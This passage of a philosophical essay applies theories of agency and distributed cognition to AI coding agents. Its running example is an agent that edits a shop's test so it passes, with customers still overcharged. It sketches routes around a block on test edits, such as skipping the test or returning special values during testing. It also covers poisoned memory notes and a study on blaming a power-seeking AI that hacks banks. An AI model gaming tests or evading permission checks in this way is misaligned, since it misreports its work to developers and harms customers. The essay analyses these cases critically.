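The online shop's test suite is a delegate too, because without it somebody would have to check the shipping charges by hand after every change to the code. The shop can also delegate the job of protecting the tests. It can add a line to the prompt asking the agent not to edit them, much as some cars in another of Latour's examples flash a light and sound an alarm until the driver fastens the seat belt. Or it can use a harness that blocks the edit, like the cars that won't start until the belt is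 fastened. Latour has his mechanic disconnect the device, and a developer who gets tired of permission requests can similarly turn them off.

*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) reports that by 2005 Latour defined an actor as whatever makes a difference. He complained that if only intentional human behaviour counted as action, it would be hard to see how a hammer or a door closer could act. He meant that things can allow, encourage or block what people do, not that a hammer makes someone hit a nail. He wanted sociologists to investigate which of these effects a thing had in each case.

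### Looking through a technology

Meanwhile, philosophers of technology were studying how tools change what people perceive and want, an approach now called mediation theory. The American philosopher Don Ihde distinguished four relations between people and technologies. The schemas below differ slightly from those in *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a FutureLearn course text from the University of Twente. The arrow points from a person to what they are attending to.

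| Relation | Schema | Everyday example | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Looking through glasses | The developer types code without noticing the keyboard |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Reading a thermometer | The developer reads a test report to learn whether the shop works |
| Alterity | human → technology (– world) | Using a cash machine | The developer gives the coding agent an instruction |
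| Background | human (– technology – world) | The hum of air conditioning | Tests run automatically overnight |

The hermeneutic relation explains what is wrong with changing the expected charge from 0 to 5. The developer doesn't watch customers pay, and learns about the shop from the test report. An agent that corrects the code changes the shop, while one that edits the test changes how the developer sees it, like someone relabelling a thermometer instead of heating the room. Feedback alone could not distinguish these two runs. Mediation theory can, without any claim about what the agent wants, although one still needs the pricing rule to know that the original test was right.

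Verbeek (2008), in *Cyborg intentionality*, argues that technologies also contribute a directedness of their own. "Intentionality" here means being directed at something, as seeing is always seeing something, and it does not require a plan. A sound recorder picks up background noise that a listener would ignore. The Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans leaves a camera's shutter open for hours by starlight, so that passing animals and ripples on a lake disappear from the picture. In such cases the device is directed at certain aspects of the world, and the person is directed at what the device produces. Verbeek replaces the dash in Ihde's hermeneutic schema with a second arrow and calls the result composite intentionality:

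human → (technology → world)

He distinguishes this from hybrid intentionality, in which a technology merges with a person's body, as when a microchip implant improves someone's sight.

If people and artefacts form intentionality jointly, they may also form intentions jointly. The shop's owners want customers to pay the right amount. Once there is a test suite, the developer also wants the suite to pass, and gives the agent that aim. Nobody could have had this aim before the tests existed, so the developer and the suite produced it together. It is better to attribute the aim to both than to either one alone.

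The developer and the test suite are still not equal partners, because only the developer can notice that a passing suite no longer serves the customers and give up the aim. A recorder's "directedness" may be no more than a thermostat's response to temperature.

### Five contributors to one edit

Latour's test of imagining a contributor gone or altered can be applied to the run in which the agent edited the test.

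| Contributor | Suppose it had been different | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Asks for correct shipping charges, not passing tests | Editing the test no longer completes the task |
| Model | Is less inclined to edit tests | The agent corrects the code |
| Tests | A second test covers the same charge | One edit is not enough |
| Permissions | The harness blocks changes to test files | The agent cannot make the edit |
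| Company that trained the model | Penalised such edits during training | The habit may never have formed |

The statement "The agent decided to change the test" leaves out most of this. The table shows several places where the shop could intervene. One is the permissions, which the shop can change in a minute without a theory of the model's goals.

However, all five contributors are on the list because they made a difference to the edit, and a hammer would qualify on the same basis. If the developer blocks changes to test files, the coding agent may search for another way to get a pass, perhaps by changing a settings file so that the suite skips the shipping test, or by adding a line to the code that returns 0 only during testing. The permissions don't search for another way, and neither does a hammer that can't reach a nail. Anyone trying to prevent the edit most needs to know that, of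 everything that made a difference to it, only the agent and the people are likely to find a way around an obstacle.

A follower of Latour could reply that further trials, with different routes blocked, would reveal this. They would, but the investigator would then need terms to describe the results, such as "persistent" and "plastic", which the philosophers who revised cybernetics used, and the definition of an actor does not include such terms.

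The philosopher Philip Brey has tried to keep what is useful in this approach without treating people and things alike. Brey (2005) places actor-network theory between realism, which holds that artefacts have agency of their own, and social constructivism, which holds that people only attribute agency to them. Brey (2014) then proposes that artefacts can play important moral roles without being moral agents. A permission setting, for example, can matter morally even though nobody could sensibly blame it. The proposal distinguishes people from hammers, but it would group the coding agent with hammers, however well the agent searches.

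### Who answers for the edit

Timaite and Castelle report that in 1994 the sociologist Monica Casper warned that attributing agency to nonhumans may deflect attention from the accountability and power of humans. Casper's paper asked what makes a fetus an agent, a question with obvious political stakes. In 2016, Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber made a related argument about autonomous weapons. They agreed with actor-network theorists that no entity has autonomy by itself, but insisted that an account of humans and machines acting together should also specify how they differ.

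The company that trained the shop's model could truthfully cite the developer's careless wording, the thin test suite and the loose permissions, and the developer could truthfully cite the model, while customers were still being overcharged. The list of five contributors shows what affected the result, but not who could have foreseen it or had a duty to prevent it.

Timaite and Castelle respond by making accountability part of the definition of agency. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "language agent", followed citations backwards and forwards, and selected a few influential definitions. They then used a scheme from linguistic anthropology to check whether each definition placed agency in an individual or spread it over several people or things. They also checked for three kinds of flexibility (controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating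 how others will react) and three kinds of accountability (being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act).

All six definitions from the mid-1990s, among them Russell and Norvig's, Wooldridge and Jennings's, and Franklin and Graesser's, included control and design. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any kind of accountability, in the form of obligations such as returning a favour. Timaite and Castelle judge the concept of agency incoherent without accountability. They see agency as a status, a kind of social licence, that people grant to one another and sometimes to machines, and give the example of California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and conclude that talk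 of AI systems with "increasing agency" makes no sense. They also warn of "agency washing", in which companies escape liability by treating their products as the ones that acted.

Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users of AI agents whether they would blame the agent for a failure, hold it answerable for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They argue that if these questions sound absurd, the system is not yet an agent in the sense that matters socially. Blaming the shop's coding agent would be odd, for example, because the developer's anger doesn't change its weights.

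Their survey doesn't establish that the engineers were confused, because definitions that leave out accountability may define something else. Timaite and Castelle themselves call the concept incoherent only "if we take relational accountability as fundamental". List treated a driving licence as evidence of an ability, whereas for Timaite and Castelle the licence itself is what matters. But when California revokes a permit, the car can still steer exactly as it did before, so a status can change while behaviour stays the same.

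Behaviour can also change while the status stays fixed. A software update might enable the coding agent to find a way around blocked permissions without changing how its users regard it. The shop would need a word for what had increased. Timaite and Castelle's own scheme offers one, because control, design and anticipation all seem to come in degrees. The agent really would be more flexible, though "increasing agency" may be a poor name for that change.

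### Experiments on blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five online studies of how participants from Britain and the United States assign responsibility in such cases. Everyone read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how foreseeable the outcome was to each party, and how likely it would have been without that party's contribution.

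In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, and a system that chose to do it by hacking. On average, they gave the AI 80 for causing the losses and the user 42. For the second study, Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people and varied how much the AI decided for itself. These were the average ratings:

| What happened in the story | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
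|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI began to seek power, and chose both the goal of getting money and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Readers assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the user when the AI chose the means. Their ratings hardly changed when it also chose the goal, and Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in causal ratings between those two versions. Only about fifty people read each version, so the study could have missed a small difference. But a system that starts to seek power has changed in a way its supervisors would want to know about. If agency were only what people attribute, and these ratings measured it, the power-seeking AI would have no more agency than the one that chose only how to carry out a request.

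The ratings shifted sharply according to who chose the means, which suggests that people's attributions depend partly on what a system does. Timaite and Castelle could fairly object that rating a fictional AI on a scale is far from holding a real one to account. The stories also concern only one kind of crime.

They also depend on who is acting. In the third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts. The person who carried out the order scored more than 80 as a cause, whereas the AI that had carried out a person's order scored 62. One explanation they offer is that people think a human is freer to disobey than an AI.

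The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had skipped its security tests. In the other, it had run them, learned that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway. Participants held the company highly responsible in both versions, which is some evidence that people won't put all the blame on an autonomous machine. Adding the company barely changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had asked only for money.

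The fifth study bears most directly on Casper's warning. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated the user, who had asked only for money, at 25 as a cause and 28 for blame, compared with 51 and 50 in the second study, although the user had done the same thing in both. The two studies recruited participants separately, so differences between the groups may account for some of the drop. But even though participants were not asked to divide a fixed total of responsibility, describing the AI as two parts seems to have made the user look less responsible.

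The shop's developer, who asked only for passing tests, is in much the same position as that user. "The coding agent changed the test" and "the model proposed the change and the harness made it" describe the same event. If the bank robbery result also holds for software, people who read the second description will blame the developer less than people who read the first.

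## Cognition spread over people, tools and programs, from 1987 onward

Whether people describe a coding agent as one thing or as a model plus a harness affects whom they blame for what it does. It also affects how well they can explain its behavior, because some of its abilities belong to neither part alone. From the late 1980s, several anthropologists, roboticists and philosophers similarly argued that human planning, remembering and calculating often happen partly outside the head, in tools, surroundings and other people. These researchers mostly studied how people and things solve problems together, whereas actor-network theorists studied what had made a difference to an outcome.

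### Action without a master plan

Lucy Suchman studied how people used machines at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, including a photocopier with a help system that assumed its users were following a plan. The system could detect actions such as opening a cover, but not what users said to each other while they puzzled over the copier, so it sometimes gave instructions for the wrong step.

Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) starts with Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two ways to cross the open sea. A European navigator charts a course and then tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination and adjusts to the wind, waves and stars along the way. The Trukese navigator can point towards the destination at any moment but can't describe the course. Suchman thought everyone, including people who have made a plan, acts more like the Trukese navigator.

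Plans are still useful on this view. *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, a collection of quotations, includes her example of someone about to canoe down rapids. The canoeist may plan to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water has to respond to the current. The plan helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to respond skillfully. Suchman therefore called plans "resources for action" and denied that they control action.

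Bratman would agree with much of this, since he also held that plans are partial and leave details for later. He and Suchman disagree about how much a plan explains. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a report that preceded the book, Suchman complained that describing an action as in accord with a plan only repeats that it is purposeful, and leaves unexplained how people fit their actions to the circumstances. The shop's coding agent might write "correct the shipping code" in its plan, but that entry doesn't specify what to do if the file is missing or the correction breaks another test. The agent has to deal with such problems as tool results reveal them.

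In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Rodney Brooks (1991) describes robots he built that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices with no plan and no central model. Most earlier mobile robots used their sensors to build a model of the room, worked out a route in the model, and then moved. Brooks divided his robots' control systems into layers, each connecting sensing directly to action. One layer keeps the robot from bumping into things, another makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places. If somebody moves a chair, the robot senses it in its new position and doesn't have to update a map.

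Someone watching such a robot might think it wanted to explore the building. Brooks wrote that the robot is a collection of competing behaviours, and that only the observer attributes central control to it. The blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013) compares this passage with Dennett's theory of consciousness. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical article, quotes Brooks's later complaint that critics had misread him as rejecting every kind of inner representation, when he had rejected only the kinds traditional in artificial intelligence.

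*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that researchers could study complete agents in real environments without robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments in it are cheaper. Coding agents now work in such environments. They are more centralised than Brooks's robots, since one model chooses every tool call, but they often do better by checking the environment again than by relying on an earlier description of it. For example, running the test suite after an edit is more reliable than predicting the result.

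### Three bearings and a chart

In November 1980 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins went to the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship, meaning to record the orders sent down to the engine room, but the navigators interested him more. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the whole navigation team, with its instruments and charts, as a system that thinks and calculates. The view that a cognitive process can be spread over several people, tools and representations is now called distributed cognition.

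Near land, the crew had to plot the ship's position every few minutes. They did this by taking bearings, which are directions in degrees clockwise from north. Suppose that a lighthouse is at 000°, a water tower at 045° and a chimney at 090°. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, share the three sightings. Here is what happens to the bearing of the water tower:

| Who handles it | What they do | Form of the bearing afterwards |
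|---|---|---|
| Bearing taker | Points a telescopic sight, called an alidade, at the tower | A hairline against a scale of degrees |
| Bearing taker | Reads the scale and reports by telephone | A spoken number |
| Recorder | Writes the number in the log and repeats it aloud | A written number |
| Plotter | Sets the number on an instrument like a protractor | The angle of a movable arm |
| Plotter | Draws along the arm, through the tower's symbol on the chart | A pencil line |

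A single line shows only that the ship is somewhere along it. The lighthouse is 3 nautical miles east and 5 north of the chart's bottom left corner, the tower is 5 east and 4 north, and the chimney is 6 east and 2 north. The lighthouse is due north of the ship, so the ship must be 3 miles east of the corner. The chimney is due east of the ship, so the ship must be 2 miles north of the corner. The line from the tower passes through the same point, because the tower is 2 miles east and 2 miles north of it.

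Every step is easy for the person who performs it. Nobody on the bridge does trigonometry, because drawing lines on an accurate chart gives the same result. The media also have different advantages. The telephone carries a number across the ship at once but keeps no record of it. The log preserves the number, and the chart shows how it relates to the other two numbers.

One person could do all of these jobs, but not quickly enough. A ship at 10 knots covers about 300 metres a minute, so a lone navigator who took one bearing a minute would be combining lines from three different places. The crew members also know different things. The bearing takers don't need to know how to use the chart, and the plotter may never see the tower. In *Channels and Substrates*, Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026) describe the ship as a case in which no crew member has all the knowledge the task requires.

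The third bearing lets the team detect a mistake that no member could detect alone. If a bearing taker misreads the tower's bearing as 047°, the resulting line misses the point where the other two cross by about 180 metres, and the three lines form a small triangle. Two lines would cross even if both bearings were slightly wrong, so they would not reveal the mistake. The plotter, who can't see the misread scale, can tell from the triangle that someone made a mistake, but not who. The bearing taker can't see the triangle.

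Hutchins therefore credited the team with perceiving, remembering and detecting errors. He accused cognitive scientists of studying what people can do with tools and colleagues and then attributing those abilities to something inside the individual. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he calls this a fundamental category error. People make a similar error if they think a language model remembers yesterday's session, when in fact the harness saved notes and put them in today's prompt.

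Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, separates several claims that Hutchins conflated. It is fairly uncontroversial that the team and its tools carry out a computation. It is more controversial that this computation is a cognitive process, and more controversial still that the team has some kind of agency apart from that of its members. Blomberg reports a compromise by the philosopher Ronald Giere, who was willing to call the team a cognitive system because it produces knowledge of the ship's position, but held that only the plotter, and perhaps one or two others, knows the position.

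### Otto's notebook

Hutchins's system has no single person at its centre, but in *The Extended Mind* (1998) the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers start from one person and ask how far that person's mind extends. They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Turning a block 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. Players therefore often turn a block on the screen to find out whether it fits.

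If a player did the same rotation in their head instead of on the screen, everyone would count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the rotation on the screen is part of the player's thinking too. Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of the cognitive process if we would call it cognitive without hesitation were it inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers then applied the idea to beliefs. In their thought experiment, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also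 believed it before he opened the notebook.

The objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it, applies equally to Inga, who could be said to have believed only that the address was in her memory. In both cases the added step explains nothing more. Clark and Chalmers also imagined a twin whose brain and body are exactly like Otto's but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so on their view the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside them differs.

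Not everything a person looks up counts as a belief. Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. The information is easy to get at.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were less sure about the fourth condition, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark applies the other three to further cases. A book in a home library doesn't meet all three. Neither does a web search on a phone, because people don't automatically accept what they find. Other people usually don't meet them either, though Clark and Chalmers thought one member of an unusually close couple might serve as the other's memory.

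### A pencil that can add

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. The nerves that control a muscle, for example, interact closely with it but are not part of it.

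Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. It must involve representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, while the states of Inga's brain have meaning without any such agreement. They add that brains process information differently from notebooks and other devices. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and a notebook has no such tendency.

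Clark accepts that a notebook does not think, but replies that a single neuron doesn't either. He claims that the notebook is part of something that thinks. In reply to the objection about meaning, he imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them when needed. Most people would count those pictures as part of the Martians' memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both objections.

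The joke about the pencil fails as a refutation, since nobody has to say that a part of a thinking system thinks. But it is still fair to ask what makes the notebook part of Otto's mind if close interaction isn't enough, given that a muscle's nerve isn't part of the muscle. Clark answers that it is the role the notebook plays in guiding what Otto does. Adams and Aizawa think no role is enough without the right kind of process, and the Martian example will persuade only people who already think a role is enough.

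Keith Butler objected instead that the brain always makes the final decision, so the notebook is only something it consults. Clark replied that, by the same standard, Inga's long-term memory would not be part of her mind either if only her frontal lobes made final decisions.

Robert Rupert's alternative avoids much of this. According to Blomberg, Rupert thinks that cognitive processes depend heavily on outside props but do not include them. On this view, an investigator still has to study the notebook to explain where Otto goes. Calling the notebook part of the system, rather than something the system depends on, makes little difference to predicting what Otto, or a coding agent, will do.

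### What a harness adds

Software engineers have arrived at a similar view for practical reasons. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the parts that engineers put around a model and compares them to the tools people use to think. A shopping list, for example, lets shoppers recognise what to buy instead of having to recall it, which is easier even though their memory is no larger. Zhou and colleagues think that memory files, written skills and standard formats help language models in the same way.

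| Addition | Difficulty for the model alone | How the task changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It retains nothing from earlier sessions | It finds the relevant fact in the prompt and need not recall it |
| Skills | It works out long procedures afresh, with varying results | It combines written steps that have worked before |
| Protocols | Its requests to tools and other agents are easy to misread | It fills in an agreed format |

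Zhou and colleagues borrow from Clark and Chalmers the idea that intelligence is not located in the model alone, but they decline to say whether the harness is literally part of a mind. They treat the boundary between the agent and its environment as a design choice that affects performance.

Some capacities necessarily come from the harness. A model whose weights stay fixed can't learn on Monday which folder holds the shop's pricing rules and use that fact on Tuesday unless the harness saves notes. The model also can't run the tests itself, so it needs the harness to find out whether they pass.

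A harness can also make a model more reliable. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose the harness checks each step and lets the model retry any step that fails the check. A step then goes wrong only if both attempts do, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The same model's chance of completing the repair rises to 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

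This calculation assumes that the check catches every mistake and that the second attempt is independent of the first. A model that has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake twice, and an agent that can edit the check may be able to pass it without getting the step right. Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes to the system around the model rather than to the model itself. A developer can test this for a particular agent by running the same model with and without each addition.

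A notes file for the shop's coding agent resembles Otto's notebook, but it meets some of the four conditions better than others. If the harness always adds the file to the prompt, the agent has the notes whenever they matter and can easily get at them. The model will usually accept what they contain, though it might question an odd entry. The most doubtful condition is that the agent accepted the information in the past, because a developer, a previous model or a stranger could have written the notes.

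Clark discusses Kim Sterelny's objection that notebooks exist in a public space, where other people can tamper with them. People can mostly trust their brain's own signals, but they have to guard against deception when they take in information from outside. Clark agrees about the danger, but replies that people don't check everything they perceive. A coding agent is exposed in the same way. If someone adds the false note "orders of exactly 50 euros pay for shipping", the agent may change the shop's test because its notes support the change, much as Otto's twin walks to the wrong street.

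A file that the agent trusts completely is more like a memory, but a false entry in it does more damage. A developer might prefer an agent that checks its notes against the written pricing rule, even though this makes the file less like Otto's notebook. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) treats integration as a matter of degree, because trust in a tool, ease of access and length of use can vary separately. Osler is writing about people who use chatbots, and warns that a chatbot that affirms a user's false beliefs can become part of the process that sustains them.

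It is also unclear how much of the harness belongs to the system. Hutchins drew the boundary where the interaction between media drops off sharply. Inside a language model, billions of numbers affect each other, but the model and the harness exchange only text, so by this measure the boundary falls around the model. Blomberg raises the same problem for the navigation team, whose telephone line carries only a few numbers. Clark prefers to ask whether learning has shaped the inner processes to rely on something outside. Developers train coding models on long tasks with tools, so by Clark's measure at least some of those tools count as part of the system.

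### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Developers can also set many agents to work on one problem. Suppose 10,000 agents spend 90 hours searching for a proof of a theorem, and a program checks each step of their argument.

Together, the agents work for 900,000 hours, or about a hundred years. One agent working for a hundred years would not necessarily do as well, because it might spend them on one bad idea. If 100 groups of agents each try a different approach, and each approach has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the groups talk at the start and all choose the same approach, the chance is 2%.

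Hutchins simulated communities of small neural networks that passed information to one another. He was surprised to find that more communication was not always better. When members of a group influence each other too soon, they can all settle on one interpretation and overlook the evidence against it. How well a large team of agents performs may therefore depend both on how good the model is and on who tells what to whom, and when.

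The program that checks the proof works like the third bearing on the ship. An agent may not notice its own mistake, but the checker will reject the faulty step, whichever agent wrote it and however confident that agent was. The checker can't decide whether the theorem is worth proving. The whole argument may also never appear in any single agent's prompt. In that case, on Giere's view, the agents and their software could produce the proof before any person knows it.

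The agents might also rely on a method that a mathematician had worked out years earlier. A researcher in distributed cognition would try to trace the method from one notebook, conversation or prompt to the next, as Hutchins traced a bearing from the alidade to the chart. An explanation that covered only 10,000 agents and 90 hours would then leave out the mathematician's earlier work. But even a complete record of how the method was passed on would not determine how much credit each person should get.

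### Whose goal it is

Distributed cognition is a good way to describe the run in which the coding agent edits the shop's test. Someone had written the shop's pricing rule into the test as a number, and the developer's report depends on comparing that number with the one the code returns. Once the agent changes the 0 to a 5, the report no longer reflects the pricing rule.

A ship's recorder could do something similar. If three lines on the chart formed a triangle, the recorder could alter a number in the log until they met at one point, but the chart would still show the wrong position for the ship. The comparison also suggests that the shop could guard against this by having the harness check the expected charge against a table of prices that the agent can't edit, much as a navigator could take another bearing.

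However, this description treats the altered number as an error only because we already know that the team is trying to find the ship. If the shop's system had the goal of producing passing tests, the same edit would be a quick and successful solution. Blomberg mentions that Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi think distributed cognition suits highly structured systems with an overall goal, because without one it is hard to interpret the activity as solving a problem. We therefore have to specify the goal before we can use the theory to explain how the system reaches it.

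On the ship this causes little trouble, since everyone aboard has good reason to avoid running aground. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's case, the navigators also move up over their careers to more difficult and responsible jobs and supervise the people below them. A supervisor who once took bearings knows how they go wrong and can ask a bearing taker to explain a bad one. Hutchins pointed out that the people in his computational system could not be described entirely in computational terms, because rank and personal relations affected who talked to whom.

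The parts of a coding agent have no comparable interests. The program that runs the tests will report a pass whether or not customers pay the right amount. The model may have goals, but being part of a successful system is no evidence that it does, just as accurate fixes are no evidence that the alidade has goals. Blomberg quotes Hutchins and a colleague as saying that goals may belong to institutions without belonging to individuals. On that view, charging the correct amount for shipping could be the shop's goal, but this depends on a theory of group agency, which distributed cognition does not provide.

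Otto's case is simpler than a language model's because he is a person before he has a notebook. The notebook helps him get to the exhibition, but he would still want to go if he lost it. The extended mind theory is about what can become part of a mind that already exists, so it can't be used to show that a language model has a mind because its notes file works well. If the model believes nothing, the file may still guide its tool calls without extending any believer's mind.

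Software is also easier to separate into parts than Otto and his notebook. Halfway through the repair, the shop's harness could send the prompt and notes to a different company's model, which would carry on from the same point. If the whole arrangement is the agent, it has replaced a part, as a ship does when a new plotter comes on watch, but if the model is the agent, another agent has taken over the job. The repair may go equally well whichever description is right.

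Copying is harder to compare with anything on a ship. Suppose the harness makes two copies of the prompt. Word choice involves chance, so one run corrects the code while the other changes the test. Both runs inherit the same notes and plan. Clark considers a human case, in which two personalities in one body share some childhood memories, and argues that a shared memory is no less part of each. If so, the notes could belong to both runs. But the developer can keep only one version of the shop's code, and the shared notes don't determine which run is carrying out the original plan.

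## Agency by observable criteria, from 2004

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders asked whether software could be a source of moral good and evil, and hoped to answer without settling whether it has a mind. In their view, nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first specifying which of its features are being observed. For example, people who disagree about whether a coding agent includes its harness may be looking at different features of the same thing.

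### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders set out their method in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, a research report from the same year. Its basic unit is the observable, a variable with a fixed set of possible values and a statement of what it stands for. Height in feet and height in metres are different observables, because the same person gets a different number in each. A level of abstraction is a finite set of one or more observables. Someone tasting a wine needs a level that includes its colour, sweetness and acidity, while a buyer needs one that includes region, vintage, supplier and price. They call a level higher, or more abstract, if it leaves out more detail.

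A system can look quite different depending on what an observer leaves out. In one example, someone watches a game of chess but can see only which column each piece is in. A bishop's move then looks like a rook's move along a row, and a rook that moves along its column seems not to move. Nothing visible determines whether a move will capture a piece, so the game looks almost random. An observer who sees only the rows has similar trouble, but the two records together are enough to reconstruct the game.

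### Three criteria and a box of beads

On the most abstract description that Floridi and Sanders consider, an agent is anything that starts a change in its surroundings. A person called Jan fits this description, and so does an earthquake. They thought it left out too much for their purposes, so they added three criteria, which an observer must judge only from the chosen observables:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
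- Autonomy: the system can change its state without an outside stimulus. This is a narrower sense than acting without outside direction.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Suppose a hospital thermostat reads the room temperature and the patients' condition and adjusts the heating. It is interactive, but it changes only in response to its readings and always by the same rule, so it meets neither of the other criteria.

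Floridi and Sanders's most detailed example is MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that the computer scientist Donald Michie built to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If MENACE loses, the operator takes out the beads that led to the loss. For each bead used, the operator puts back two if the game is a draw and four if MENACE wins.

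Say a box contains two beads for the centre and two for a corner, so the chance of playing the centre is 2 in 4. If the operator draws a centre bead and MENACE wins, four beads replace that one, and the chance rises to 5 in 7. After enough games, MENACE stops losing. Whether it is an agent depends on what the observer can see:

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
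|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the beads and the instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

To someone who sees only its moves, MENACE appears to change how it chooses them over a long series of games. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that it always draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. Only the number of beads changes, and the beads are part of the machine's state.

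### The coding agent at two levels

The online shop's coding agent can also be an agent at one level and not at another. On Monday, the developer asks it to repair a failing shipping test. The agent reads twelve files before it finds the pricing rules, and the harness saves a note of where the rules are. On Tuesday, a similar test fails and the developer makes the same request. The agent opens the pricing rules first.

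Suppose the developer observes only the request, the order in which the agent opens and changes files, and its final message. At this level the agent is interactive, because the request affects what it does and its edits affect the shop. It is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because it moves from file to file with no visible stimulus. It is also adaptable, because the same request now leads it to work differently, so it meets all three criteria for being an agent.

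An engineer adds the model's weights, the complete prompts, the saved note and the random numbers used to pick each word. The developer seemed to see two rules, one for each day, but the engineer sees a single rule F with an extra input:

f(Monday)(request) = F(request, no note)

f(Tuesday)(request) = F(request, Monday's note)

F is the same on both days. At the engineer's level the agent is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

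Floridi and Sanders accept this result. They hold that whether a system is an agent always depends on the level, but that some levels suit a given purpose better than others. Users of commercial software usually can't see its code, so a level that leaves out the code is appropriate for them.

Oddly, this means a company could make its product an agent by keeping the code secret, and undo that by publishing the code. The same problem applies to people. Learning changes the connections between a person's neurons, and an observer who could record every connection might treat them as part of the person's state, like MENACE's beads. The person would then no longer count as adaptable. MENACE's adaptability disappears when someone opens the boxes, whereas a stockbroker's order, one of Dennett's real patterns, remains real even for Martians who can track every particle.

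Even two engineers who can see the whole system may disagree about whether the agent's rule has changed. If the company retrains the model on Monday's transcripts, the weights change. An engineer who treats the weights as the rule will say that it has changed. Another might treat the weights as part of the agent's state and say that the rule is the arithmetic applied to them, which is the same as before.

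### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both respond to the patient, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but the observer can't tell which is which, and Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

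Floridi and Sanders define moral goodness by a threshold function, which takes the values of the observables and returns a number. An agent is good if that number never exceeds an agreed tolerance. For a program that filters email, the function might return the percentage of messages the program sorts wrongly.

Suppose that the shop's faulty code overcharges 40 customers by 5 euros each in a week. With a tolerance of zero, the verdict on the coding agent depends on which function the shop chooses:

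| Threshold function | If the agent corrects the code | If it changes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failing tests | 0, so good | 0, so good |
| Euros overcharged in a week | 0, so good | 200, so evil |

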